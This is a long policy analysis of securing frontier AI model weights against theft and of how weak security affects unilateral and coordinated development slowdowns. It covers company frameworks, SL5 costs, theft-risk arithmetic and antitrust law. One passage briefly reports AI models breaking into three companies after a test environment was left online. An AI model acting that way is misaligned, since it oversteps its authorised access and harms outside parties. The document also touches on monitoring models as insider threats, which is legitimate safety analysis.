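OpenAI can lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

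A theft could trigger any of these exceptions. The thief would have an equally capable model, probably with few safeguards, and the original developer would no longer have a lead. The frameworks would then allow the developer to relax its own safeguards or resume work, as expected from the argument about leads.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy in those terms, but it already included an exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, but it would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. People often call the policy an unconditional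 pledge to pause despite this exception.

Anthropic (2026) withdrew the general promise in Version 3.0, announced on 24 February. The company argued that if one developer stopped to install safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet. There was also a practical reason to withdraw the promise. RAND thought that robust protection against leading states was not yet possible and would need help from national security agencies, so a company that kept the promise might have had to stop for years.

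The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving models past the threshold for automated AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
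- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it did pause some training in the summer of 2026.

The first commitment explicitly makes the pause depend on a lead, and therefore on security. If Anthropic discovered that China had stolen its model, the commitment would lapse. If it only suspected a theft, it might not have the clear evidence it needs to start the delay. The policy does not define how many months make a lead "significant", and Anthropic judges that for itself.

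The second commitment requires evidence about competitors' security, which is hard to get. Legal standards with outside checks would make that evidence easier to get. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for rules requiring developers of advanced models to protect their weights, test their defences regularly and work with the government against major attackers.

### What AI Lab Watch found, and what has changed

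In 2025, AI Lab Watch concluded that the three companies' plans reached only SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI. It thought most of the benefit of security required SL5. It also doubted that the companies would carry out even these plans, because strong security is expensive and every framework had an exception.

According to the review, OpenAI's High standard sounded like SL2 or slightly better, but was too vague for anyone to tell whether the company met it. Google DeepMind gave no details that would make its plans credible. Anthropic had promised that a future standard, ASL-4, would stop state-level attackers from stealing its weights, but had not said how.

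AI Lab Watch was most critical of ASL-3's exception for insiders. It suspected that Anthropic added the exception at the last minute because it could not meet the old standard, though Anthropic gave a different reason. The exception also leaves a company exposed to many outsiders, because an outsider who hacks the account of any insider it covers can do whatever that insider can.

The review asked companies to say what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and to admit when they fell short. Anthropic's 2026 policy comes close by separating what the industry should do from what the company will do alone. But its recommendation is still about SL4, and the company no longer commits to ASL-4.

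Google DeepMind has raised its security standard for dangerous misuse from SL2 to SL2+, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes. Its highest standard is still SL4. OpenAI has applied its Critical threshold for the first time and started rewriting its framework. The plans are therefore more candid and somewhat stricter than in 2025, but none of the three frameworks requires SL5, even for a model that could automate AI research.

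### What developers achieve now

Most evidence about present security consists of informed guesses. Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave a similar estimate in her talk *Security*, although she thought some frontier companies were much further behind. In August 2026 IFP wrote that AI companies could not prevent well-resourced, state-backed attackers from stealing model weights.

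These judgements are not fully independent. Ladish said that conversations with RAND's authors influenced him, and IFP also draws on RAND's work. Thiergart based her estimate on dealings with the companies, but that was more than a year before Anthropic and OpenAI did their 2026 security work. That work has probably raised their security, but neither company has published an outside assessment rating it on RAND's scale.

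If the guesses are still roughly right, the leading companies have about enough security against commercial rivals to pause for a few weeks, but not enough to pause for a year while China tries hard to steal their models.

### How long SL5 would take and what it would cost

In 2024, RAND estimated that SL5 would take about five years, which would put it in 2029. The SL5 Task Force, a group of around 40 people from across the industry, wants American developers to be able to deploy it by about mid-2028. Thiergart thought SL5 was needed in one to two years and that the work was probably already three years late. IFP notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. If these timelines hold, SL5 will become available at about the same time as the models that most need it, and any delay would leave those models with weaker protection.

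Much of the difficulty is that AI companies' systems are complex. Each company has employees' laptops, code repositories, training clusters, customer services and software from many outside suppliers, and an attacker may need only one way in. Thiergart therefore wants developers to radically simplify their systems and perhaps disconnect some from outside networks. Developers would also have to treat their own models as potential insider threats.

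Developers cannot simply copy how governments protect secrets. Thiergart saw the same problems with slow clearances, strict compartments and remote sites as in guarding methods. Thiergart also said there was no time to move the whole hardware supply chain to the United States.

It is also unclear whether a developer could let people use a model under SL5. This is a problem for the simplest pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, in which companies devote all their computing power to serving customers. A developer could keep its newest model under SL5 and continue selling older ones, but rivals could then keep distilling the older models.

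Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but admitted that he had no well-calibrated estimate. If that meant giving up a third of its computing power, the earlier formula based on IFP's figures gives a rough idea of the loss:

3.25 × log₂(1.5) ≈ 1.9 months of progress

A company with an eight-month lead over China could absorb this loss, but one with a two-month lead over an American competitor would lose nearly all of its lead. The loss could be larger, because strict security also slows the people doing the research. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its own models requires about 20% extra computing power, which is a firmer figure but a narrower measure.

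Ladish thought competition gave companies enough reason to reach SL3, and some of them SL4, but not SL5. A company that paid for SL5 would fall behind, while everyone would share the benefits of preventing a catastrophe. Thiergart suggested that governments reward companies that reach a given level, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules.

### Preparing SL5 before it is needed

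A developer could reduce these burdens by preparing for SL5 before operating under it. It would design suitable buildings, order the hardware and write the software, but wait to impose the most restrictive rules until a model needed them. Researchers could work normally in the meantime. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* follows this approach.

Being ready to switch to SL5 helps only if the developer can finish the switch before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose the switch takes three months, but the developer's tests give only two months' warning that a model will be able to automate AI research. The model would then be under the old security for a month. At a monthly theft rate of 0.10, the chance of theft during that month would be about 10%. Practising the switch could reveal delays in advance, and switching early would avoid the gap but slow research.

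Switching also does not recover a copy that has already been stolen, or close a backdoor left by an earlier intruder. The developer would have to search its systems for backdoors before putting the new model on them, or move the model to a facility that had been secure from the start.

IFP proposes building such a facility for the US government. Defence and intelligence agencies would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the government's AI testing body) and research organisations such as RAND. They would agree on guidelines for protecting weights at SL4 or SL5, drawing on RAND's existing data centre guidelines, and build a prototype. Companies could then transfer highly sensitive weights to it "if the situation demands it". RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and an enterprise-scale version $277–345 million.

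The pilot data centre would run models, not train them. That limits its use in a race but suits a pause, when a developer needs to study its newest model without building the next one. The developer could begin the pause by moving that model to the government's cluster and deleting its own copies. If it kept a working copy in its ordinary data centres, a thief could steal that copy instead.

The cluster would have to run enough copies of the model for researchers to use the pause well, and a small prototype might not, even if it held the weights securely. Even a large cluster would not protect the company's training methods, which would remain with the staff who developed them. The government would also gain physical control of the company's most valuable model, so it and the company would need to agree beforehand on who could use the model and when the company would get it back.

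## Slowing down in order to become secure

A developer that cannot yet protect its models may also have reason to slow down while it improves its security. If a thief can copy each new model soon after the developer trains it, training the next one sooner gains the developer little and gives the thief a more dangerous model. The main argument concludes instead that the developer must keep racing, because a thief could erase any lead it relied on to slow down.

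Edouard Harris made an early version of this argument to The Washington Times (2024). He was the technology chief of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, and had asked insiders at leading AI companies about their security. He said that people who opposed slowing down for fear of China were under "an illusion", because thieves were already routinely stealing American work and the United States had no lead to protect.

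Harris's claim about the past was too strong. Epoch AI's measurements put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones on average between 2023 and 2025, so the United States did have a lead, regardless of what had been stolen. But the case for slowing down depends only on a high chance that thieves will take the more dangerous models of the next few years.

### The case for a larger lead later

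The AI Futures Project made a more careful version of the argument in August 2026, in its proposals for slowing American developers by law. It wrote that these companies were far from being able to keep out state attackers. If they raced to superhuman AI, China might therefore have the same capabilities right after them. If they slowed their capabilities work while "sprinting to increase security", the United States might have a larger lead over China at superhuman levels. The project says only that this is possible, and calls all its proposals tentative.

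A slowdown could enlarge the later lead by giving developers more time to secure their systems before they built the models most worth stealing. It would also slow the progress of Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, an accusation that China's commerce ministry called groundless, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

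The United States would still give up part of its present lead. That could be a good trade, because a month of lead matters more once models can do AI research, which is when the leader most needs time for safety work.

### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project describes four kinds of rule. It would start with the simplest and move towards those that work better but need more preparation.

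- A temporary pause, already described, would stop companies from improving any frontier model.
- Compute allocations would reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, perhaps 70% and 25%.
- An older-models rule would let companies use AI in AI research only if the model had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.
- Risk limits would require each company to keep its estimated risk of causing an existential catastrophe below a threshold, such as 1% a month. Outside assessors with the access of employees would make the estimates.

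The government would impose either compute allocations or the older-models rule, not both. The 1% figure comes from an example in which racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and risk limits reduce that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

The AI Futures Project thinks risk limits would be best if competent assessors ran them. Its main complaint about compute allocations is that they provide most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak. It would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and the models can help more with safety research.

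Weak security partly reverses this preference. The AI Futures Project concedes that if developers are poorly protected against theft and distillation, spending longer at lower capability levels might be good, because competitors would have less to take. It presents this as a limitation of risk limits and does not recommend a different rule for poorly secured developers. But its reasoning favours compute allocations, because they delay development at those lower levels. A full pause would have a similar effect, though the project intends it only as a stopgap.

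Risk limits could also miss the harm from theft. An assessor estimates the danger from one company's operations over a set period. If a spy copies a model and a foreign laboratory builds something catastrophic from it a year later, the estimate does not include that harm.

When security is weak, the older-models rule works less well than compute allocations. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, it allows faster progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. Developers would therefore have models worth stealing earlier, while their security was still poor. They would also probably sell each new model before using it in their own research, which would help the public prepare but let others start distilling it early.

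Anthropic has adopted a mild version of this rule. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait gives people time to study the model, but thieves can still copy the weights on the first day.

### An illustrative comparison

The effect of slowing down depends on when the leader reaches a dangerous capability level, when it finishes its security work, and when its rival reaches that level unaided. The numbers in this example are invented.

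Suppose the leader, at full speed, is 12 months from a model that can automate AI research. Its rival is four months behind and works at two-thirds of the leader's full speed. The rival's remaining work would take the leader 16 months, so it will take the rival 24 months if it steals nothing.

If the leader races, it reaches the milestone at month 12 with poor security. A thief copies the model, and the rival has it running about a month later. If the leader slows to two-thirds of its normal speed, it reaches the milestone at month 18 with its security work finished. The rival then has to get there on its own, at month 24, so the leader is six months ahead instead of about one.

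| What happens | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader races and a thief takes the model | Month 12 | Month 13 | 1 month |
| Leader slows and finishes its security in time | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months |
| Leader slows, but security is late and a thief takes the model | Month 18 | Month 19 | 1 month |
| Leader slows, but the rival needs only 16 months | Month 18 | Month 16 | Rival leads by 2 months |
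| Leader races and nobody takes the model | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |

If security is running late, the leader can keep its models below the dangerous level for longer. With security finished at month 21, it would wait until then and have a three-month lead. In general:

lead after slowing = R − max(P, S)

Here R is the month the rival arrives unaided, P is the month the slowed leader could arrive, and S is the month the leader finishes its security work. Slowing gives a larger lead than racing if the result is more than one month, which is the lead that theft would leave. In the example, the rival must therefore arrive after month 19. If the rival would arrive at month 16, the leader does better to race, even though theft would leave it only one month ahead.

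The formula assumes that nobody steals an earlier model during the slowdown. The slowed leader moves no faster than its rival, so it could not rebuild its lead after such a theft. If a thief took the leader's current model at month nine, the rival would have it running a month later and would reach the dangerous level at month 19, one month after the leader. That is the same lead the leader had after racing.

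The leader can reduce this danger by slowing most at the beginning, when its security is weakest. If it paused for six months and then worked at full speed, it would still arrive at month 18. But a thief who got in at month three would steal a less advanced model, and the rival would arrive at month 22 instead of month 19. The leader would have to fix its worst weaknesses during those six months, because after that its models would improve quickly.

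The example may also make racing look worse than it is, because it treats theft as certain and immediate. If the theft rate were instead constant from month 12, then by the earlier formula a racing leader with a possible 12-month lead would keep an average of 7.0 months at a monthly rate of 0.10, more than the six months from slowing. At a rate of 0.30, it would keep only 3.2 months. Racing and slowing would preserve the same lead at a rate of about 0.13, which is roughly an 80% chance of theft within a year.

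That break-even rate is lower if racing also helps the rival. If distilling better American models let the rival arrive earlier, in month 20, slowing would give the larger lead at any theft rate above about 0.075. Nobody has measured the real rate, but IFP judges that companies cannot stop well-resourced state attackers, which suggests the rate could be high for a model a state badly wanted.

### What could go wrong

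Companies might slow down and still neglect their security. In her 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said the industry was not on track to have even the option of deploying SL5. A limit on computing power would not change this by itself, because security work mostly needs engineers, suitable hardware and secure buildings. A company could also put its spare resources into serving more customers.

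Anthropic has recently shown that a company can use a delay for this work. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks "to improve its security and alignment", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Pretraining is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff moved to security, alignment and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, and that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

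That number comes from the company and does not show how serious the problems were or how many remain. Six weeks is also very short compared with the years SL5 would take. A government could tie a slowdown more firmly to security by letting a company resume only after independent attackers had tried and failed to steal its weights. Amodei's proposed law would do part of this by requiring companies to assess their security whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and by letting regulators block training that posed an unacceptable risk.

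A second worry is that strict security would slow the safety research that the extra time is meant for. It could also use up that time too early, when models are weaker and safety researchers learn less from them. However, much of the work that security hinders is capability research, which a slowdown restricts anyway, and engineers with less capability work to do can help with security. In the example, slowing also gives the leader a longer lead after it reaches the dangerous level, when safety researchers have the strongest models to study.

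The rules would need some changes to allow for security work. The suggested compute allocations would leave companies only 5% of their computing power for everything else. Ladish guessed that SL5 could take a third of a company's budget, though much of that would not be spent on computing power. The government could count security towards the safety share, but it would have to exempt this work from publication, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help attackers.

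A company that slows down alone could also fall behind an American competitor. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in the weeks before his announcement. A government rule would reduce this problem by slowing every American developer at once.

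The AI Futures Project relies on the United States speeding up again if it has to, but the government might not end the slowdown in time. In the example, suppose the leader learns at month 12 that its rival will arrive at month 16. The leader has made eight months' worth of progress and needs four more months at full speed, so it can tie its rival only if it returns to full speed that day. Each additional month at two-thirds speed while the government debated would put it about ten days behind, and each month of a full pause would put it a month behind.

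The government could prepare for this by deciding in advance what would end the slowdown. The AI Futures Project suggests relaxing the risk limit if China accelerates. A trigger like this would not work if intelligence agencies failed to notice a Chinese project. IFP wants the agencies to improve their collection and analysis on foreign AI development, which would give earlier warning. Compute allocations would help too, since a company that had kept a small research programme going could probably restart faster than one that had stopped completely.

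The United States currently seems more likely to refuse a slowdown than to prolong one. In September, President Trump said efforts to get his administration to slow AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could help China overtake the United States, according to WYSO.

A willing government might also act too late. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose a slowdown with almost no preparation. A commenter on its blog replied that no existing law clearly allows this, and that a new law and its rules would take four to six years. Another commenter answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, and that the government had already held back AI models without a specific law. If the slower estimate is right, the SL5 Task Force's target of mid-2028 would pass long before any rule took effect, and any slowdown before then would have to be voluntary.

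### Whether security has to come first

Requiring full security before any slowdown could defeat the purpose of both. Developers would keep racing during the years it takes to reach SL5, and might build a model that can automate AI research before they could protect it. That model could then be stolen before the slowdown began.

IFP comes closer to putting security first. It would extend the American lead and protect weights now, and slow only the kinds of automated AI research that pass a threshold for severe risk. A reader of the shorter version by Fist and Khan objected that extending the lead seemed to mean continuing the work that pacing would restrain. The two goals conflict less than this suggests, because export controls, defences against distillation and better security mostly hold rivals back instead of speeding up American research. But IFP's sequence works only if the better security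 is in place before developers reach the threshold.

A capability level is a more defensible deadline for securing the weights. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* lists protections a company needs when its AI greatly speeds up AI research, including security that stops a state from stealing the weights. From that level on, a thief can use a stolen model to help build the model's successors. A developer can start slowing down well before its security is complete, and should if it would otherwise reach that level unprotected and its rival is far enough behind.

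Developers should first take the security measures that need only weeks or months, such as cutting standing access to weights and blocking outbound traffic, because a theft halfway through the slowdown could erase the gain from it. They also need to begin the lengthy preparations for SL5 before they slow down.

The members of the AI Futures Project are confident that aggressive pacing should begin by about the time AI can do all of a company's software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some of them think it would clearly be good to start now, and others see little or no benefit in that yet. All of them support testing a milder slowdown immediately, partly because a government that waits for agreement that companies have reached the milestone may find that the companies have already passed more dangerous ones.

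The choice depends heavily on which forecast is right. If that milestone would arrive at the end of 2027 and SL5 in mid-2028, American developers would need to delay the milestone by at least six months to have SL5 ready first. If the milestone would not arrive until 2030, they could finish the security work without slowing down, provided they started now.

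## Coordinated slowdowns and their least secure member

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its American competitors, so the second step of Amodei's plan reduces that risk by having companies slow down together. But a rival outside the agreement, such as China, could still try to steal from any of them. If the companies have all stopped at about the same level, the rival can catch up with all of them by copying one company's model.

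### The combined risk of theft

In March 2026 a White House official spoke of "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Suppose five companies slow down together, and each has a 10% chance of losing its model to a thief within a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that nobody loses a model is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59%. The chance of at least one theft is therefore 41%. For n members with risks p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

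chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The table also gives the average usable pause with a 12-month lead over China, using the earlier formula, in which the first theft ends the pause. All the risk figures are invented.

| Yearly theft risk of each member | Chance of at least one theft | Usable pause |
|---|---|---|
| Five at 10% | 41% | 9.3 months |
| One at 40%, four at 5% | 51% | 8.6 months |
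| One at 40%, four at 2.5% | 46% | 9.0 months |
| Five at 5% | 23% | 10.6 months |

A joint slowdown is slightly less secure than its weakest member because the other members add their own risks. If one company has a 40% risk of a security breach and four others have a 5% risk each, the combined risk is 51%.

The least secure member is the best place to improve security. Cutting its risk to 5% lowers the combined risk to 23%, while halving the risk at all four other companies lowers it only to 46%. The stronger companies would therefore gain more from helping their least secure competitor than from improving their own defences.

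One company's weak security is not a reason for the others to slow down without it. That company has a model worth stealing whether or not it joins a coordinated slowdown. If it kept racing while the others slowed down, a thief could steal a better model from it than any of the others had.

### When the weakest member matters less

The calculation assumes every member has a model near the frontier. If the weak member's model is a year behind the best American one, it is probably worse than what China already has, since Chinese models are about seven months behind. Stealing it would then gain China little, and counting only the other four members lowers the combined risk from 51% to 19%. If the weak member is three months behind, a theft would still move China forward by about four months.

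A slowdown can remove this protection. If the agreement sets a ceiling on capability, the leaders stop there while the companies behind them catch up. A member with poor security might have a harmless model in the first month and one worth stealing by the sixth. The agreement could let members approach the ceiling only once their security was good enough to protect a model of that strength.

A company with a weak model can also hold valuable secrets, because it may have hired researchers from the leading company or received safety findings from other members.

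Distillation creates a similar problem without any theft. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* discusses a plan in which American companies would first release new models only to trusted partners, to delay Chinese distillation. If several companies have comparable models, access to any one of them could be enough for Chinese developers, so the other companies' limits could achieve almost nothing if one company sold its model to everyone.

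### Shared suppliers and shared attackers

Thefts from different companies are not fully independent, because the companies buy chips, software and data from many of the same suppliers. A thief who got into one supplier might reach several of its customers.

Suppose there is a 5% yearly chance that a thief uses a common supplier to steal all five models and can then choose the best. If the members' 10% risks left this out, the combined risk rises from 41% to 44%, the same as if a sixth member with a 5% risk had joined. If the 10% figures already included it, the combined risk is only about 28%, because some of the thefts that the 41% figure counted separately would happen together.

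Hackers have already stolen data from one supplier, Mercor. A mistake involving an outside firm can also undo a developer's precautions. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's models broke into three companies after a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Nobody stole a model, but a thief could exploit the same kind of mistake.

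The companies also face the same attackers. An intelligence service that wants any frontier model will probably start with the easiest target and move to the others if that company improves its defences. In the example, reducing the weak member's risk to 5% cut the combined risk from 51% to 23%. If the attackers then doubled the risk at every company to 10%, the combined risk would rise back to 41%, so securing the weak member would still help, but much less than in the simple calculation.

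### An early design for pausing together

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme in which the results of safety tests decide when companies pause. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, stops work on similar models and publishes no related research.
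3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and makes it safer.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a coordinated pause. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, or each hire the same auditor, who would tell all of them when to stop and resume. In the fourth version, the law would require tests and pauses. They thought companies should eventually face a legal requirement, but considered the shared auditor especially promising because companies might accept it.

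The scheme deals with theft mainly in the fourth step. Alaga and Schuett wrote that a developer should try harder to prevent leaks and theft once its model has failed a test, and that in future this might take "military-grade information security" able to keep out nation states. But, as with SL5, a developer that starts building this security only after a failed test will be too late. A thief could also take the model before anyone has tested it.

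The scheme calls for the other developers to strengthen their safety controls where appropriate, but it sets no minimum level of security for everyone. Under the weakest-link argument, this omission matters a great deal, because the other developers have similar models that may have the same dangerous capability, and a thief could learn from the announcement which companies to target. The scheme also has no rule for what everyone should do if one of the models is stolen during the pause.

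Some parts of the design would make copying harder. Developers would restrict access to similar models already on sale, which would limit distillation, and would keep frontier model weights and related research private.

Alaga and Schuett thought people worried too much that China would catch up during a pause. They expected pauses to be short and chip controls to hold China back. They also believed that fear of the Communist Party's reaction gave Chinese companies less reason to build frontier language models. This last argument has not held up well, and none of the three accounts for model theft.

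### Why companies cannot easily prove their security

A joint slowdown requires each member to trust that the others have stopped and that the others' models are safe from theft. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's condition that companies must be able to "verify that the others have actually stopped". A company could meet that condition and still have poor security.

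Security is hard to prove because a company would have to show that nobody can get in, even with methods it has never seen. A company that has never detected a theft may have good defences or poor detection. Publishing details of its defences would help attackers, and admitting a weakness might attract them.

Hiring people to attack the company gives better evidence, but not enough. To be 95% confident that an attempt to steal the weights has less than a 5% chance of success, the company needs testers to fail 59 times in a row. Even a 5% chance is too high if real attackers make two serious attempts a month, because they would then have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once within a year. Showing with the same confidence that the yearly risk is below 10% would take nearly 700 failures in a row. The testers would also have to be as good as a leading state's spies, and most people with that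 skill work for governments.

Inspectors have to rely partly on checking which security measures a company has in place. They can count the accounts with access to the model weights, check that the clusters block outbound traffic, and see whether the company has implemented the measures RAND lists for a given security level. Inspectors could tell the other members of the slowdown only whether the company had passed, which would keep the details from attackers and competitors. A pass would show that the company had taken sensible precautions, but those precautions might still fail against China.

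Members would also need to know quickly about a suspected theft, since they might want to end the pause. The company that lost its model has reasons to stay silent, including protecting its reputation and avoiding the other members' anger. A member that wanted to resume training could also exaggerate a suspected theft, much as Alaga and Schuett worried that leading companies might dishonestly trigger a pause to delay competitors. Members could report suspicions in confidence to a government agency, which would investigate and decide whether to tell the others.

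### Sharing findings and letting evaluators in

Companies slow down together partly so that each can learn from the others' safety work, but a secret is easier to steal when several companies know it. In the example, a training method known only to one of the stronger members has a 5% chance of being stolen each year. If that member shares it with the other four, the chance rises to 51%, assuming methods are as easy to steal as models.

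Coordinated pausing makes some of this sharing hard to avoid. When one model fails a test, other developers have to stop work on "similar" models. Alaga and Schuett suggested judging similarity by architecture, size, training data or computing power, which developers usually keep secret. A shared auditor could compare the models and tell a company to stop training one of them without revealing how a competitor had built the one that failed.

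When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released models. They may have feared that regulators would object to anything more, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Using released models also limited what either company could learn about the other's unpublished methods. But a pause is most likely to concern unreleased models, so similar tests during a pause would reveal more about those methods.

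Outside evaluators need extensive access to be useful. Under Amodei's plan, they would see a company's internal systems, training processes and safety practices, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. They would therefore be insiders, and an organisation that placed evaluators in all five companies would know secrets from each. A spy might find it easier to recruit one of that organisation's employees than to break into five companies.

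Alaga and Schuett warned that auditors are unlikely to have the defensive resources of the top developers and might add another layer of vulnerability. They suggested that auditors view model weights in rooms cut off from outside networks. Evaluators could also do all their work on the developer's machines, take no files away, and assign separate staff to each company. A thief who broke into the evaluators' offices would then find very little.

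### What competition law allows

American competition law may punish companies for agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering its justification. Felstead argues that a joint pause could look like such an agreement. He adds that the features that make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for leaving, would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

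Of Alaga and Schuett's four versions, Felstead considers voluntary pauses the legally safest and a contract between companies the riskiest. The shared auditor falls between them, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Complying with a legal requirement would not be a conspiracy, and the requirement would also cover a careless company that refused to join voluntarily.

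In September 2026, soon after Amodei called for pacing, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the four had illegally coordinated to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026).

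Legal fears also limit cooperation between labs that is only about security. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. According to Just Security, its director testified that members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

Officials doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The current head of antitrust at the Justice Department offered to meet any company with a concern. In a 2014 statement, the government reassured companies that share technical details of cyberattacks, but the statement does not clearly cover agreements about the pace of development.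 The security part of a joint slowdown is therefore legally safer than the slowdown itself.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, would protect companies that exchange information and assistance to prevent certain risks, including theft or distillation by a hostile state. It would also protect companies that agree to delay training or release, provided that they first tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they are addressing and how. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost solely to address the risk.

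The bill defines assistance to include software, hardware and personnel, so a strong member could lend engineers to a weak one, as the arithmetic implies it should. However, the bill would only require a company that received shared information to control how it used the information, and does not expressly require the company to protect it from theft. The information-sharing exemption also does not permit boycotts, so members that refused to share findings with an insecure competitor might face a legal challenge.

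Senators also tried to put an antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether safety cooperation needed special protection.

### Standards, audits, pooled facilities and mergers

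A common minimum standard is the simplest way to deal with a weak member. In the example, a standard that brought all five companies to a 5% risk would reduce the combined risk from 51% to 23%. It would also close a gap in company frameworks such as Google DeepMind's, which can allow weaker security if other companies' security is no better. But members might agree on a level the weakest already meets, which would change nothing.

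OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and model it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

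A voluntary standard protects a joint slowdown only if every company with a frontier model adopts it, because attackers can still steal a model from an insecure company outside the agreement. SpaceXAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to common technical standards in the Paris call for AI safety and security, but that Google and Meta had not signed.

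Audits would show whether members met the standard. In September several leading companies signed a voluntary commitment with the White House that requires internal controls, a team to run them, an external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes companies' freedom to choose their own auditors, without government licences. This is a weakness for a joint slowdown, because the least secure member has the most reason to pick a lenient auditor. Members could instead choose an auditor together or let a government agency assign one.

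Pooling the most dangerous models in one secure facility gives thieves fewer places to try. If five companies each have a 5% risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 23%. A single site holding all five models would lower that chance as long as its own risk was below 23%. However, it would attract more attackers than any one company, and a successful thief could take every model. IFP's proposed government data centre could be that site if it were large enough.

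Members would also need strict barriers inside the site, so that one company's staff could not study another's model. The site would not protect training methods, including those known at the least secure company.

Merging the projects would go further by replacing several companies' decisions with one. A single project would not need to check whether its competitors had paused, and could apply one set of rules to everyone. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a version of this idea from OpenAI's charter, which promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

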